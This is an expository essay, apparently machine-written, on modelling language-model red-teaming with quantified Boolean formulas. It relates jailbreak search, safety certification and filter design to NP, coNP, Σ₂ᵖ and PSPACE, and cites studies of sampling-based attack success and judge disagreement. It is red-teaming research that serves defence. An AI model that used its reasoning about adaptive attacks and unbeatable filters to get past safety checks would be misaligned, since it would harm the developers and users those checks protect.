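# Quantified Boolean formulas as a model of adaptive red-teaming

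## Attack, certification and quantified formulas

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to find its faults before a hostile party does. For a language model, it means searching for inputs that make the model produce output its developer wants to prevent, such as working instructions for a weapon or a convincing fake news story. People do some of this searching by hand, and programs do much of the rest by generating candidate prompts in bulk and keeping those that work. An *exploit* is a successful input or a successful way of choosing inputs.

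A single exploit is enough to prove that a model is vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming that collects examples without trying to measure anything as a type of "existence proof". The phrase fits because anyone can run the model on the input and confirm the result. Complexity theorists call such short, quickly checkable evidence a *witness*. To *certify* a model is to establish that no exploit exists. A single run provides almost no evidence for this, because the claim covers every input the attacker might have chosen and, if the attacker can hold a conversation, every follow-up to every reply.

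Neither claim is true or false until somebody has fixed which inputs count, what counts as harm and how the model runs.

### What has to be declared

Chouldechova and colleagues write the response of a system L as R = L(P; φ), where P is the prompt and φ is the settings, namely the system prompt, the maximum length of the reply and the rule for choosing words. A *judge* J takes the prompt and response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The *threat model* specifies which inputs the attacker may use, what access they have (for example, whether they can rewrite the system prompt) and how many resources they can spend. Chouldechova and colleagues include a probability distribution over harmful goals in their threat model because they want to estimate success rates. A certificate needs only the set of allowed inputs, because it must hold for all of them, however rare.

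The choice of judge can change the result of a red-teaming test. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found 23 that gave no definition of harm. They then used eight evaluators from that literature to score 1,040 responses that two Llama models had produced under one automated attack. On identical outputs from Llama-3, the success rate was 1.9% by one evaluator and 7.7% by another. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, while OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, though only the moderation tool's gap survived a correction for multiple comparisons. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the responses. The 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had labelled as real successes.

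A certificate relies on the judge's boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, even if that boundary is wrong. A proof that no input could make the moderation tool raise a flag would not rule out fake news, because the tool has no category for misinformation. The quantifiers introduced below range over inputs and moves, so they cannot correct the judge's errors.

The decoding rule matters just as much. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the decoding rule uses those probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to several models with no disguise or trickery. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful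 answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74.0% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

If each sample is harmful with probability p, then at least one of K independent samples is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with p = 0.01 and K = 392, where this probability is about 98%.

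Sampling causes a more serious problem for certification. The usual formula for next-token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so under unrestricted sampling every possible text, including harmful text, has some chance of appearing. "No harmful output can occur" is therefore false of any such model, however well its developer trained it. The developer can instead declare a deterministic rule, such as greedy decoding, or count the random seed as part of the input, which amounts to letting the attacker retry until a seed works. Either choice makes the model an ordinary function from inputs to outputs. The developer can also certify only that the probability of harm stays below some threshold, but that is a claim about how many seeds lead to harm, and counting is a different operation from saying "there is" or "for all".

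### From a network to a circuit

That function has a finite description in bits. A Boolean circuit consists of connected AND, OR and NOT gates, each of which takes bits and returns a bit. A network running on hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, often sixteen or fewer, unlike the real numbers with unlimited decimals that textbooks often use. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers is therefore a function from 32 bits to 16 bits. Every function of that kind can be computed by a Boolean circuit, and the chip that runs the network contains one for multiplication. Producing a token takes a fixed number of such operations, connected in a fixed pattern, so the whole computation is a circuit too.

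A full reply requires one copy of this circuit for each token the reply may contain, with the token chosen by each copy fed into the next. The judge is an efficient program on inputs of bounded length, so it also has a circuit, which goes at the end. The result is a single circuit C that takes the attacker's input x and returns C(x) = 1 if the output counts as harmful and 0 otherwise. This construction requires a complete declaration of how the model runs, including the order in which the hardware adds numbers, because rounding makes the sum depend on that order.

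The size of C grows in proportion to the work of running the model. For a model with eight billion weights, C has roughly ten trillion gates per token. The number of possible inputs is far larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 17,000 bits to write down, and there are 10^5000 such prompts. Although checking one prompt is routine, checking all of them one by one is impossible, so any certification of the model must rely on reasoning about C as a whole.

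The bounds on numerical precision and length are both needed here. If inputs or replies could be arbitrarily long, no single finite circuit would cover them all.

A circuit converts easily into a formula. Each gate gets its own variable, and the formula requires that variable to match what the gate computes from its inputs. The formula's size grows only in proportion to the circuit's. The new variables add no real choices, since the circuit's inputs determine their values.

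### Satisfiability, quantifiers and the formula game

A Boolean formula combines variables that are true or false (1 or 0) with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some assignment makes a given formula true. The formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) is true exactly when x and y differ, so x = 1, y = 0 satisfies it. The formula x ∧ ¬x has no satisfying assignment.

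The search for an exploit is a satisfiability problem: is there an x with C(x) = 1? In symbols, this is ∃x C(x) = 1, where ∃ means "there is". A certificate that no exploit exists would prove the negation, ∀x C(x) = 0, where ∀ means "for all". The symbols ∃ and ∀ are called *quantifiers*, and a statement can contain both.

A *quantified Boolean formula*, or QBF, is a Boolean formula preceded by a quantifier for each variable. *Backdoors for Quantified Boolean Formulas* (2026) gives the standard notation Q₁x₁…Qₙxₙ.φ, where each Q is ∃ or ∀. The string of quantifiers is the *prefix*, and φ, which has no quantifiers, is the *matrix*. Because every variable is quantified, the formula is either true or false. Evaluation starts from the left. A formula that begins with ∃x is true if the rest is true for x = 0 or for x = 1, and one that begins with ∀x is true if the rest is true for both.

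This evaluation is also a game. An existential player sets the ∃ variables and tries to make the matrix true, while a universal player sets the ∀ variables and tries to make it false. They move in the order of the prefix, and each sees all earlier moves. A *strategy* is a rule that determines a player's next move from the moves made so far, and a winning strategy wins against any opponent. A QBF is true exactly when the existential player has a winning strategy, and false exactly when the universal player has one.

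The teaching notes *PSPACE-Complete Problems* illustrate this with the matrix above, in which x and y must differ. In ∀x∃y, the existential player moves second and wins by setting y to the opposite of x. If the order is reversed to ∃y∀x, the existential player must choose first, and the universal player wins by copying that value.

### A filter with one setting

The order of moves has a direct interpretation in red-teaming. Suppose a harmful request has two phrasings, 0 and 1, and a filter in front of the model can block one of them. The filter's setting d is the phrasing it blocks, and the attacker picks a phrasing a. The model is safe when a = d.

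The formula ∃d∀a(a = d) means that some setting d is safe against every phrasing a, so the defender must choose before the attacker. If d = 0, phrasing 1 gets through, and if d = 1, phrasing 0 gets through, so the formula is false. Swapping the quantifiers gives ∀a∃d(a = d), where the defender chooses after seeing the attacker's phrasing. The defender can then block either phrasing by setting d = a, so this formula is true.

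The formula ∃d∀a(a = d) describes a defence that the developer fixes before the attack, and ∀a∃d(a = d) describes a patch that the developer makes once the attack is known. A developer who has patched every exploit in last year's reports has shown something of the form ∀a∃d, at least for those exploits, but may still have no single setting that stops every attack. With twenty bits instead of one, the request has about a million phrasings. Each phrasing has a setting that blocks it, but a fixed setting blocks only the phrasing that matches it. A statement of the form ∃d∀a implies the corresponding ∀a∃d statement, because a setting that holds against all attacks stops each one, but the converse can fail.

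Patching also fails if the attacker may try again after seeing the patch. The claim then becomes ∀a∃d∀a′(a′ = d), where a′ is the second attempt, and it is false for the same reason as before. An *adaptive attacker* is one who chooses inputs after seeing the defence, the model's earlier replies, or both. In a QBF, a player's move can depend on any variable further left in the prefix.

The notation leaves out secrecy and chance. If the defender set d by tossing a coin and hid the result, an attacker with one attempt would succeed only half the time. A QBF cannot express this, because each player sees every earlier move. That convention is usually right for worst-case certification, since a defence that depends on secret settings will fail when they leak.

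### Classes of problems

Each switch between ∃ and ∀ in the prefix is a *quantifier alternation*, and complexity theorists sort problems by how many alternations they need. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input, which is the usual formal definition of "efficiently". NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short witnesses that an efficient algorithm can check, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers have such witnesses. Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ add one alternation. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input length, with no limit on time. In the table, R is a final check that runs in polynomial time, and x and y range over strings of polynomial length.

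| Class | Form of the claim | A red-teaming claim of that form |
|---|---|---|
| NP | ∃x R(x) | Some prompt makes the model produce harmful output |
| coNP | ∀x R(x) | No prompt makes the model produce harmful output |
| Σ₂ᵖ | ∃x∀y R(x, y) | Some filter setting is safe against every prompt |
| Π₂ᵖ | ∀x∃y R(x, y) | Every prompt has a filter setting that makes it safe |
| PSPACE | ∃x₁∀x₂∃x₃… R(x₁, x₂, x₃, …), with a number of moves that may grow with the input | The first player can force a win in a long game |

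Whoever wants the claim to be true plays ∃, so the roles depend on the claim. The attacker plays ∃ in the first row of the table, and the defender plays ∃ in the row for Σ₂ᵖ. Negating a claim swaps ∃ and ∀. For example, if no filter setting is safe against every prompt, then for every setting there is a prompt that beats it. So the defender's question in Σ₂ᵖ is the attacker's question in Π₂ᵖ with the answer reversed.

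The table could continue with three alternating blocks of moves, then four, and so on for any fixed number. These classes together form the *polynomial hierarchy*. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (2026) describes it as a game between Alice, who plays ∃, and Bob, who plays ∀, in which each further alternation adds a round. The number of rounds is fixed at each level, but PSPACE also covers games whose number of rounds grows with the size of the instance.

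Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, uses the same pattern for AI agents: a declared interface, k alternating blocks of moves of bounded length, and a final checker that runs in polynomial time. The checker may use random bits, provided that it accepts each complete record with probability at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. A majority vote over independent runs then makes errors rare without changing the set of accepted tasks. Many red-teaming judges are language models that sample their verdicts, so someone has to establish that they meet this probability condition. Repeated calls to a judge are also not independent if their errors are correlated.

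P lies inside both NP and coNP. Each of those lies inside both Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ, because one can always add a quantifier over a variable that the check doesn't use. The whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE, because an algorithm with no time limit can try every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory. Nobody has proved that any two of the classes in the table differ, though most complexity theorists believe they all do.

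A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is an efficient procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B then gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. Satisfiability is complete for NP. QBF with a single switch from ∃ to ∀ is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, and QBF with no limit on the number of switches is complete for PSPACE.

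Writing a red-teaming question as a QBF shows that the question is no harder than QBF, but not that it is as hard. Proving that it is as hard requires a reduction in the other direction, which turns an arbitrary formula into a network, a judge and a set of inputs such that the attack succeeds exactly when the formula has a specified truth value. In this subject, it is easy to mistake the first reduction for the second.

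Completeness also concerns families of instances that grow without limit. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) illustrates this with checkers. An 8 × 8 board has finitely many positions, so its complexity in this sense is of no interest, and theorists study an N × N version instead. A single deployed model with fixed weights and a capped input length likewise has finitely many possible inputs. Complexity classes apply to the general problem, in which the network is part of the input and may be of any size.

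### Meyer, Stockmeyer and alternation

The hierarchy began as a by-product of a paper on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. In 1971 and 1972, Stephen Cook and Richard Karp had shown that many familiar problems were as hard as satisfiability. Larry Stockmeyer, a graduate student at MIT, and his adviser Albert Meyer wanted to understand harder problems. The headline result of their 1972 paper is that a certain question about regular expressions provably needs exponential memory. Fortnow remarks in a blog post, *Favorite Theorems* (2005), that the second half of the paper, which introduced the hierarchy, gave the field one of its most important concepts.

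That second half grew out of a question, recounted in *Beyond NP*, about whether a given Boolean formula has a shorter equivalent. It has one if *there is* a shorter formula that agrees with the original *for all* assignments, so the question has the form ∃∀. Neither this problem nor its complement appears to be in NP. Meyer and Stockmeyer defined a hierarchy of classes for such problems and showed that QBFs with a fixed number of alternations are complete for each level. They wrote of these formulas, "We do not claim that the languages Bₖ are natural problems." In separate 1977 papers, Stockmeyer and Celia Wrathall worked out the definition by quantifiers used in the table above. Stockmeyer and Meyer also removed the limit on alternations and proved that the resulting problem, now known as QBF or TQBF, is complete for PSPACE.

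Stockmeyer later studied counting, which is relevant to models that sample their output. According to Fortnow, he showed that a polynomial-time algorithm that could get instant answers to problems in Σ₂ᵖ could estimate, to within a small factor, how many witnesses an NP problem has. If the witnesses are the random seeds that lead to harmful output, this is the kind of estimate needed to check whether the probability of harmful output exceeds a threshold.

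The link between quantifiers and games took its modern form in 1981 with *Alternation*, in which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer combined two conference papers from 1976. A nondeterministic machine, the theoretical device used to define NP, may branch at each step and accepts if at least one branch accepts. *Alternation* added *universal* branching, where the machine accepts only if all branches accept. The paper describes a process that starts child processes, waits for their results and combines them, using OR for existential branching and AND for universal branching. Polynomial-time machines limited to a fixed number of alternations decide exactly the problems at the matching level of the polynomial hierarchy. Without that limit, they decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

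Fortnow restates the PSPACE result as a game. Two players take turns writing down bits for a polynomial number of steps, and a fixed, efficient judge then decides the winner from what they wrote. Deciding whether the first player has a winning strategy is PSPACE-complete. A conversation that a harm classifier scores at the end has much the same structure. The important difference is that the second player in Fortnow's game can choose each move freely, while a model under greedy decoding has exactly one reply to any given history.

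## One bad input against all inputs

If the model is deterministic and the attacker sends a single prompt, only the attacker has a choice to make. The attacker asks whether C(x) = 1 for some prompt x (∃x), and the certifier asks whether C(x) = 0 for every prompt x (∀x). On one view, this difference in quantifiers explains the whole gap between red-teaming and certification.

An attacker can show that a model has an exploit by sending the developer a prompt that works. If the model has no exploit, no known form of evidence would let the developer show this just as convincingly and always be short enough to send. Better training data or full access to the weights would not change this, because the developer's claim has to hold for all inputs. The same problem arises for firewalls and any other program that runs quickly and accepts an enormous number of inputs.

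Neural networks might still have structure that makes universal claims about them easy to settle. Ruling that out requires a reduction from arbitrary formulas to networks.

### A formula written as a network

Many networks are built from weighted sums and rectified linear units, which together are enough to compute logic. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

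Take a formula that joins m clauses with "and", where each clause joins a few literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. Satisfiability is already NP-complete for formulas of this shape with three literals per clause, a problem known as 3-SAT. Feed the variables to the network as bits. The literal x has the value x, and the literal ¬x has the value 1 − x. If s is the sum of a clause's literals, the network computes the clause as

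c = 1 − ReLU(1 − s)

and its output as

ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ − (m − 1)).

When no literal in a clause is true, s = 0 and c = 0. When at least one is true, 1 − s is zero or negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and c = 1 however many literals are true. The output is 1 if c = 1 for all m clauses. If c = 0 for any clause, the c values sum to at most m − 1 and the output is 0.

The formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) has m = 2, so the last unit subtracts 1.

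| Input x₁x₂x₃ | s₁ = x₁ + x₂ | c₁ | s₂ = (1 − x₁) + x₃ | c₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 |
| 111 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 |

If the three bits are a prompt and the judge counts an output of 1 as harmful, the exploits are exactly the satisfying assignments. The strings 010, 011, 101 and 111 are exploits.

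The translation uses one ReLU per clause and one more at the end, so a formula with 1,000 clauses becomes a network with 1,001 ReLUs. A fast method for finding exploits in arbitrary networks would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly. Since an exploit is a short witness, the attack problem is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete. Certification is the same question with "yes" and "no" exchanged, so it is coNP-complete.

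### What a certificate would have to rule out

Nobody can certify the network above, because four of its eight inputs are exploits. Adding the clauses ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ gives a network with m = 4 that outputs 0 on all eight inputs. We could show this by running the network eight times, but it is better to reason from the formula. The clause ¬x₂ requires x₂ = 0, so the first clause requires x₁ = 1. The second clause then requires x₃ = 1, which contradicts ¬x₃. These few steps are a complete certificate, and they would still work if the network had a thousand more inputs that did not appear in these clauses.

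Short certificates like this exist for many safe networks, but probably not for all. If every safe network had one that an efficient program could check, anyone could prove that a formula is unsatisfiable by translating it into a network and presenting the network's certificate. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short, checkable proof, and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false.

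*Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) concludes that, unless NP = coNP, no efficient deterministic verifier with polynomial-size certificates can be both sound and complete for language models. A sound verifier never accepts a certificate for an unsafe model, and a complete one accepts some certificate for every safe model. A developer who gives up completeness can still have a sound verifier, such as one that works for one family of models and gives no verdict on the rest.

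The translation also requires its inputs to be bits. The four clauses (x₁ ∨ x₂), (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) cannot all be true. But if an attacker may enter x₁ = x₂ = ½, every literal equals ½, every clause sum equals 1, and the network outputs 1. The restriction to bits is natural for a language model, since a prompt is a string of tokens and each token has a whole-number code. It is not natural for a network that reads sensor values, and it caused a problem in the first published proof.

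### From collision avoidance to prompts

That proof is in an appendix to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper about a program for verifying ReLU networks. Their main test case was a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each. Earlier tools had handled networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. In the appendix, Katz and colleagues argue that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that meets given linear constraints produces an output that meets others. The clause formula above comes from their proof, but they added up the clauses and required the total to equal m, while the version above uses a last ReLU to turn the total into a verdict of 0 or 1.

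To handle real-valued inputs, Katz et al. (2017), in *Reluplex*, attached an extra piece to each variable that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, intending this to force x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this condition also allows values in between. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for example, both terms are 0 and the condition holds. Their replacement, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

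The 2017 theorem of Katz and colleagues was correct, but Sälzer and Lange found a second gap in its proof, in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. The proof used the input itself as the witness, but a witness has to be short, and a real number may have endless digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list that records whether each ReLU passes its input through or returns 0. Once the list is fixed, the whole network is linear, and linear programming finds a suitable input in polynomial time if one exists. It also follows that whenever the constraints can be met, some input of polynomial length meets them.

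Sälzer and Lange proved hardness even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. In a separate construction with more layers, they proved it for networks whose weights are all zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. The problem also remains hard when the inputs are restricted to a small region. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that certification with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard for every set of inputs that contains an open set, such as a ball of any radius around a trusted input.

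The proof starts from a graph whose edges carry positive or negative weights and builds a network that computes the sum of w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. The output is positive for some input exactly when the graph's nodes can be split into two groups so that the weights of the edges between the groups add up to more than zero. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete. Halving every input halves the output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive arbitrarily close to the origin. The ball can therefore be as small as we like, and shifting the biases moves it to any other centre.

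A small number of inputs makes certification easier, but only up to a point. For a network with one hidden layer of m units and d inputs, checking at most 2m^(d−1) directions is enough. With 1,000 units and three inputs, that is a manageable two million, but each further input multiplies the bound by 1,000. Froese, Grillo and Skutella left open whether a cleverer method could avoid an exponent that grows with d. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) have since given strong evidence that none can. They proved that deciding whether an ℓ-layer ReLU network ever has a positive output is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the input dimension, for every ℓ ≥ 2. Theorists believe that problems hard for W[1], W[2] and so on have no algorithm whose exponent stays fixed as the chosen parameter grows. The paper also concludes that simple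 enumeration is close to the best possible method, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

The question closest to red-teaming is whether an attacker can change a classifier's answer by slightly changing a given input. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that deciding this is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers (*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Theorem 3.1). Given an input x, a radius ε and a classifier f, the attacker wins if there is an x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate and has f(x′) ≠ f(x).

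The reduction starts from a point whose coordinates are all ½ and sets the radius to ½, so the attacker can move each coordinate anywhere between 0 and 1. The classifier treats a coordinate above ½ as true and any other as false. It assigns the starting point to class 0, and it assigns any other point to class 1 exactly when the truth values satisfy the formula. An attack succeeds if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

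Marro and Lombardi assume that every input has a representation of the same bounded size and that distinct inputs are at least some distance μ apart. Image formats and 32-bit numbers satisfy these assumptions, while the set of all fractions between 0 and 1 does not. The size bound keeps the witness short. The gap μ makes true and false separable. A ReLU network is continuous, so it must rise from 0 to 1 within a gap that contains no inputs, as (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ))/μ does. From the theorem they derive that proving a classifier robust around one input is coNP-complete, and they extend the attack result from ReLU classifiers to all polynomial-time classifiers.

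Feng and Stiller state the corresponding results for prompts. An instance in their deterministic setting contains a model M, a judge J of its outputs, and limits on prompt and reply length. M and J are explicit circuits or programs with a stated polynomial time limit. The paper is about models that leak protected text, but the results also cover other kinds of harm because J may be any efficient test of the output. Deciding whether some prompt makes M produce an output that J flags is NP-complete (Theorem 1), and deciding whether no prompt does is coNP-complete (Theorem 2). In the hard instances, the model outputs a fixed secret string exactly when the prompt spells out a satisfying assignment. The judge only compares the output with that string, so the difficulty comes from the model, not the judge.

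The length limits are written in unary, so a limit of 1,000 tokens adds 1,000 symbols to the instance. Membership in NP depends on this encoding. In binary, a 40-bit number can express a limit of a trillion tokens, and a prompt of that length would not be a short witness.

Feng and Stiller present Theorems 1 and 2 as instances of earlier results on satisfiability and robust classification. Their contribution here is to set out the assumptions for language models. The theorems don't rely on a cryptographic assumption, unlike earlier work on backdoors that nobody can detect or trigger without a key. However, the model in these theorems is an arbitrary circuit, and a circuit built to evaluate a formula need not resemble a trained transformer.

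Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied transformers more directly in 2025. According to Feng and Stiller, they asked whether some input satisfies a given transformer encoder, a network that processes its whole input at once. This corresponds to the attacker's problem of deciding whether a bad input exists. Certification is the same problem with the yes and no answers swapped, so any complexity classification of the attacker's problem gives the complementary classification for certification, provided the set of inputs and the arithmetic stay the same.

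### When the defence is still to be chosen

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed model. A developer who is still building the model also makes a choice, and makes it before the attacker does.

In the small network for (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃), suppose the developer sets some of the bits as a defence and the attacker, who wants an output of 1, sets the rest. If the developer controls only x₁, every setting fails, because the attacker can answer x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 1 with x₃ = 1. If the developer controls x₂ and x₃, setting both to 0 is safe, because x₁ = 0 makes the first clause false and x₁ = 1 makes the second one false. The question of whether the developer has a safe setting has the same ∃∀ form as the earlier one about a filter with a fixed setting.

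Theorem 3.7 of Marro and Lombardi covers the general version, in which the developer's bits are the network's parameters. They ask whether a ReLU network has a valid set of parameters θ under which its answer stays the same everywhere within distance ε of one given input. Under the same assumption about input precision as before, this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even though the network has to be robust around only one input.

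The developer must choose valid parameters. A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust, so the problem would be trivial if the developer could always choose parameters that produce one. Each instance therefore includes an efficient test of which parameters are valid, and the hard instances allow only parameters equal to 0 or 1. As printed, the theorem requires only that *if* θ is valid then the network is robust, a condition that any invalid θ would meet. The condition should be that θ is valid *and* the network is robust, as the proof requires.

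Feng and Stiller's Theorem 5 gives the same classification for language models. A defence is a string d of at most β bits that modifies the model in some specified way. The instance also lists harmless prompts with the outputs they must still produce, which rules out a defence that refuses everything. Deciding whether some permitted d leaves no harmful prompt is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In the hard instances, the only harmless prompt on the list is the empty one, and every defence answers it correctly, so all of the difficulty comes from the two quantifiers and none from the requirement to stay useful.

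The result depends on how the developer may intervene. If the options are a short explicit list, the problem becomes coNP-complete again. To show that none of five defences works, it is enough to present an exploit for each defence that keeps the harmless outputs intact, and five exploits are still a short witness. Feng and Stiller describe an even easier case, in which the developer can install a trusted filter that runs the judge on every reply and substitutes a known safe text whenever the judge flags it. No prompt can then produce a flagged output. The filter repeats every mistake the judge makes, but it fully solves the formal problem. Theorem 5 is about developers who have exponentially many possible modifications and no such filter.

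Marro and Lombardi offer their theorem as a reason why researchers keep breaking published defences. They cite a long series of cases, including defensive distillation, a training method meant to make classifiers harder to fool. The theorem is consistent with these failures but is weak evidence about their cause, because it concerns the hardest instances, which they built from formulas, and the broken defences were particular trained networks. Marro and Lombardi also name other advantages of the attacker that could explain the failures. An attacker can query the finished model and concentrate on one input, while the defender must protect many inputs without losing accuracy.

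### Three meanings of "harder"

The claim that certification is harder than attack may mean any of three things. The first is that an exploit is short evidence of danger, while safety has no equally short evidence in general. The second is that an incomplete search can prove a model vulnerable but never safe. The third concerns the developer's problem of choosing a defence that works for all inputs, which puts a "there exists" before the "for all".

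The lack of short evidence does not determine how long it takes to find the answer. An exact algorithm for attack is also an exact algorithm for certification. If a program finds an exploit within T steps whenever one exists, and it has found nothing after T steps, the model is safe. A certifier can likewise find exploits by fixing the prompt one bit at a time. For the three-bit network, it first checks whether all prompts that begin with 1 are safe. They are not, so it checks those that begin with 10. Those are not all safe either, and since 100 is safe, 101 must be an exploit. A 1,000-token prompt, at about 17,000 bits, would take about 17,000 such checks, far fewer than 2^17,000. Attack and certification therefore have the same worst-case running time, apart from a factor of roughly the prompt's length.

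Given an aircraft network, an input and a radius, the program of Katz and colleagues either finds an input within that radius that changes the network's advice or establishes that none exists. For one test input, it found such inputs at radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05 in 135, 239 and 24 seconds. It ruled them out at radii of 0.025 and 0.01 in 609 and 57 seconds, so the quicker of these two runs took less time than two of the three successful attacks. For another test input, ruling them out took from 6 seconds at the smallest radius to about four hours at the largest.

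Anyone can check a reported bad input by running the network on it and seeing the advice change, but accepting that no such input exists means trusting the program, which used floating-point arithmetic and could in principle make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues listed proofs that outsiders could check as future work. The coNP result limits such proofs. Unless NP = coNP, some safe networks have no proof of polynomial length, however much time the verifier spends.

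Marro and Lombardi note that a heuristic attack proves a classifier vulnerable if it succeeds but proves nothing if it fails. They also consider incomplete certifiers, which can prove robustness but not vulnerability. These methods compute a lower bound on the distance to the nearest successful change. If that bound exceeds ε, the classifier is robust, and if it doesn't, the classifier may still be robust. Neither method has a logical advantage, and which one succeeds more often in practice depends on the models.

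Finding an exploit is also hard. The problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP. If a network is built from a difficult formula with one satisfying assignment among 2ⁿ, an attacker has no known method that is reliably much better than trying a vast number of prompts. Checking an exploit is easy once somebody has found it, but that doesn't make the search easy. The common summary "attack is in NP, certification is in coNP, so attack is easier" is therefore mistaken.

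The argument that one algorithm serves both purposes does not extend to designing a defence. Even if a developer had a machine that could instantly find an exploit in any proposed defence or confirm that there is none, the developer would still have to find a safe proposal, and 200 bits of choice allow about 10^60 of them. If the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which most theorists believe but no one has proved, no polynomial-time method can solve the design problem in general, even with that machine. In that sense defending is harder than attacking, but the comparison is between building an unbreakable model and breaking a finished one. Once the model is finished, the only remaining question is again whether ∀x C(x) = 0.

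## A conversation as a game of many moves

An attacker with a chat window can send a harmless question, read the answer and choose the next message to suit it, repeating this twenty times before asking for what they want. On a second view of the gap between red-teaming and certification, this makes ∃x C(x) = 1 and ∀x C(x) = 0 too simple. An attacker's claim about a conversation has the form "there is an opening message such that, for every reply, there is a second message such that, for every reply to that one, …". If the number of turns can grow, this is a QBF with no limit on its alternations, and the general problem is PSPACE-complete.

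The view depends on the words "for every reply". Something must be free to give different replies, and what it is determines the complexity of the problem.

### What the attacker gains by waiting

Suppose a customer-service model asks each caller one of two security questions, 0 or 1, and releases account details to anyone who gives the matching answer. The attacker, who knows both answers, sends an opening message x₁, the model replies with question y, and the attacker sends answer x₂. The attack succeeds if x₂ = y. For an attacker who reads the question first, the claim is

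∃x₁∀y∃x₂(x₂ = y),

which is true, because x₂ can copy y. For an attacker who has to write both messages in advance, the claim is

∃x₁∃x₂∀y(x₂ = y),

which is false, because x₂ = 0 fails against y = 1 and x₂ = 1 fails against y = 0.

If the model instead picks its question by tossing a fair coin, the adaptive attacker still always wins and the fixed script wins half the time. With k such questions in a row, all of which must be answered correctly, the script's chance of winning falls to 2^(−k), while the adaptive attacker's stays at 1. For twenty questions, the script needs about a million attempts on average. That may not matter to an attacker who can restart without limit, but it does matter to one whose account locks after three failures.

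The benefit of adapting is not always so large. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, give the example of building a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat works with probability 1/2, and building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. The fixed plan "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375. An adaptive plan that stops digging as soon as there is a moat, and builds anyway after three failed digs, succeeds with probability 0.46875 and takes 2.75 actions on average instead of 3. Its chance of success is higher only because it allows a third dig. Digging again doesn't harm an existing moat, so the fixed plan "dig, dig, dig, build" also succeeds with probability 0.46875, but it always takes four actions. Checking for a moat therefore reduces the average number of actions without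 raising the chance of success.

### Why QBF is PSPACE-complete

The two halves of the proof show that a small amount of memory is enough to evaluate any QBF and that a QBF can express any problem solvable with a small amount of memory.

For the first half, an algorithm removes the leftmost quantifier and evaluates the rest of the formula with that variable set to 0. It saves the one-bit result, erases the rest of its work, and evaluates the same formula again with the variable set to 1. It then combines the two results, using "or" if the quantifier was ∃ and "and" if it was ∀. Once no quantifiers remain, every variable has a value and the algorithm evaluates the matrix.

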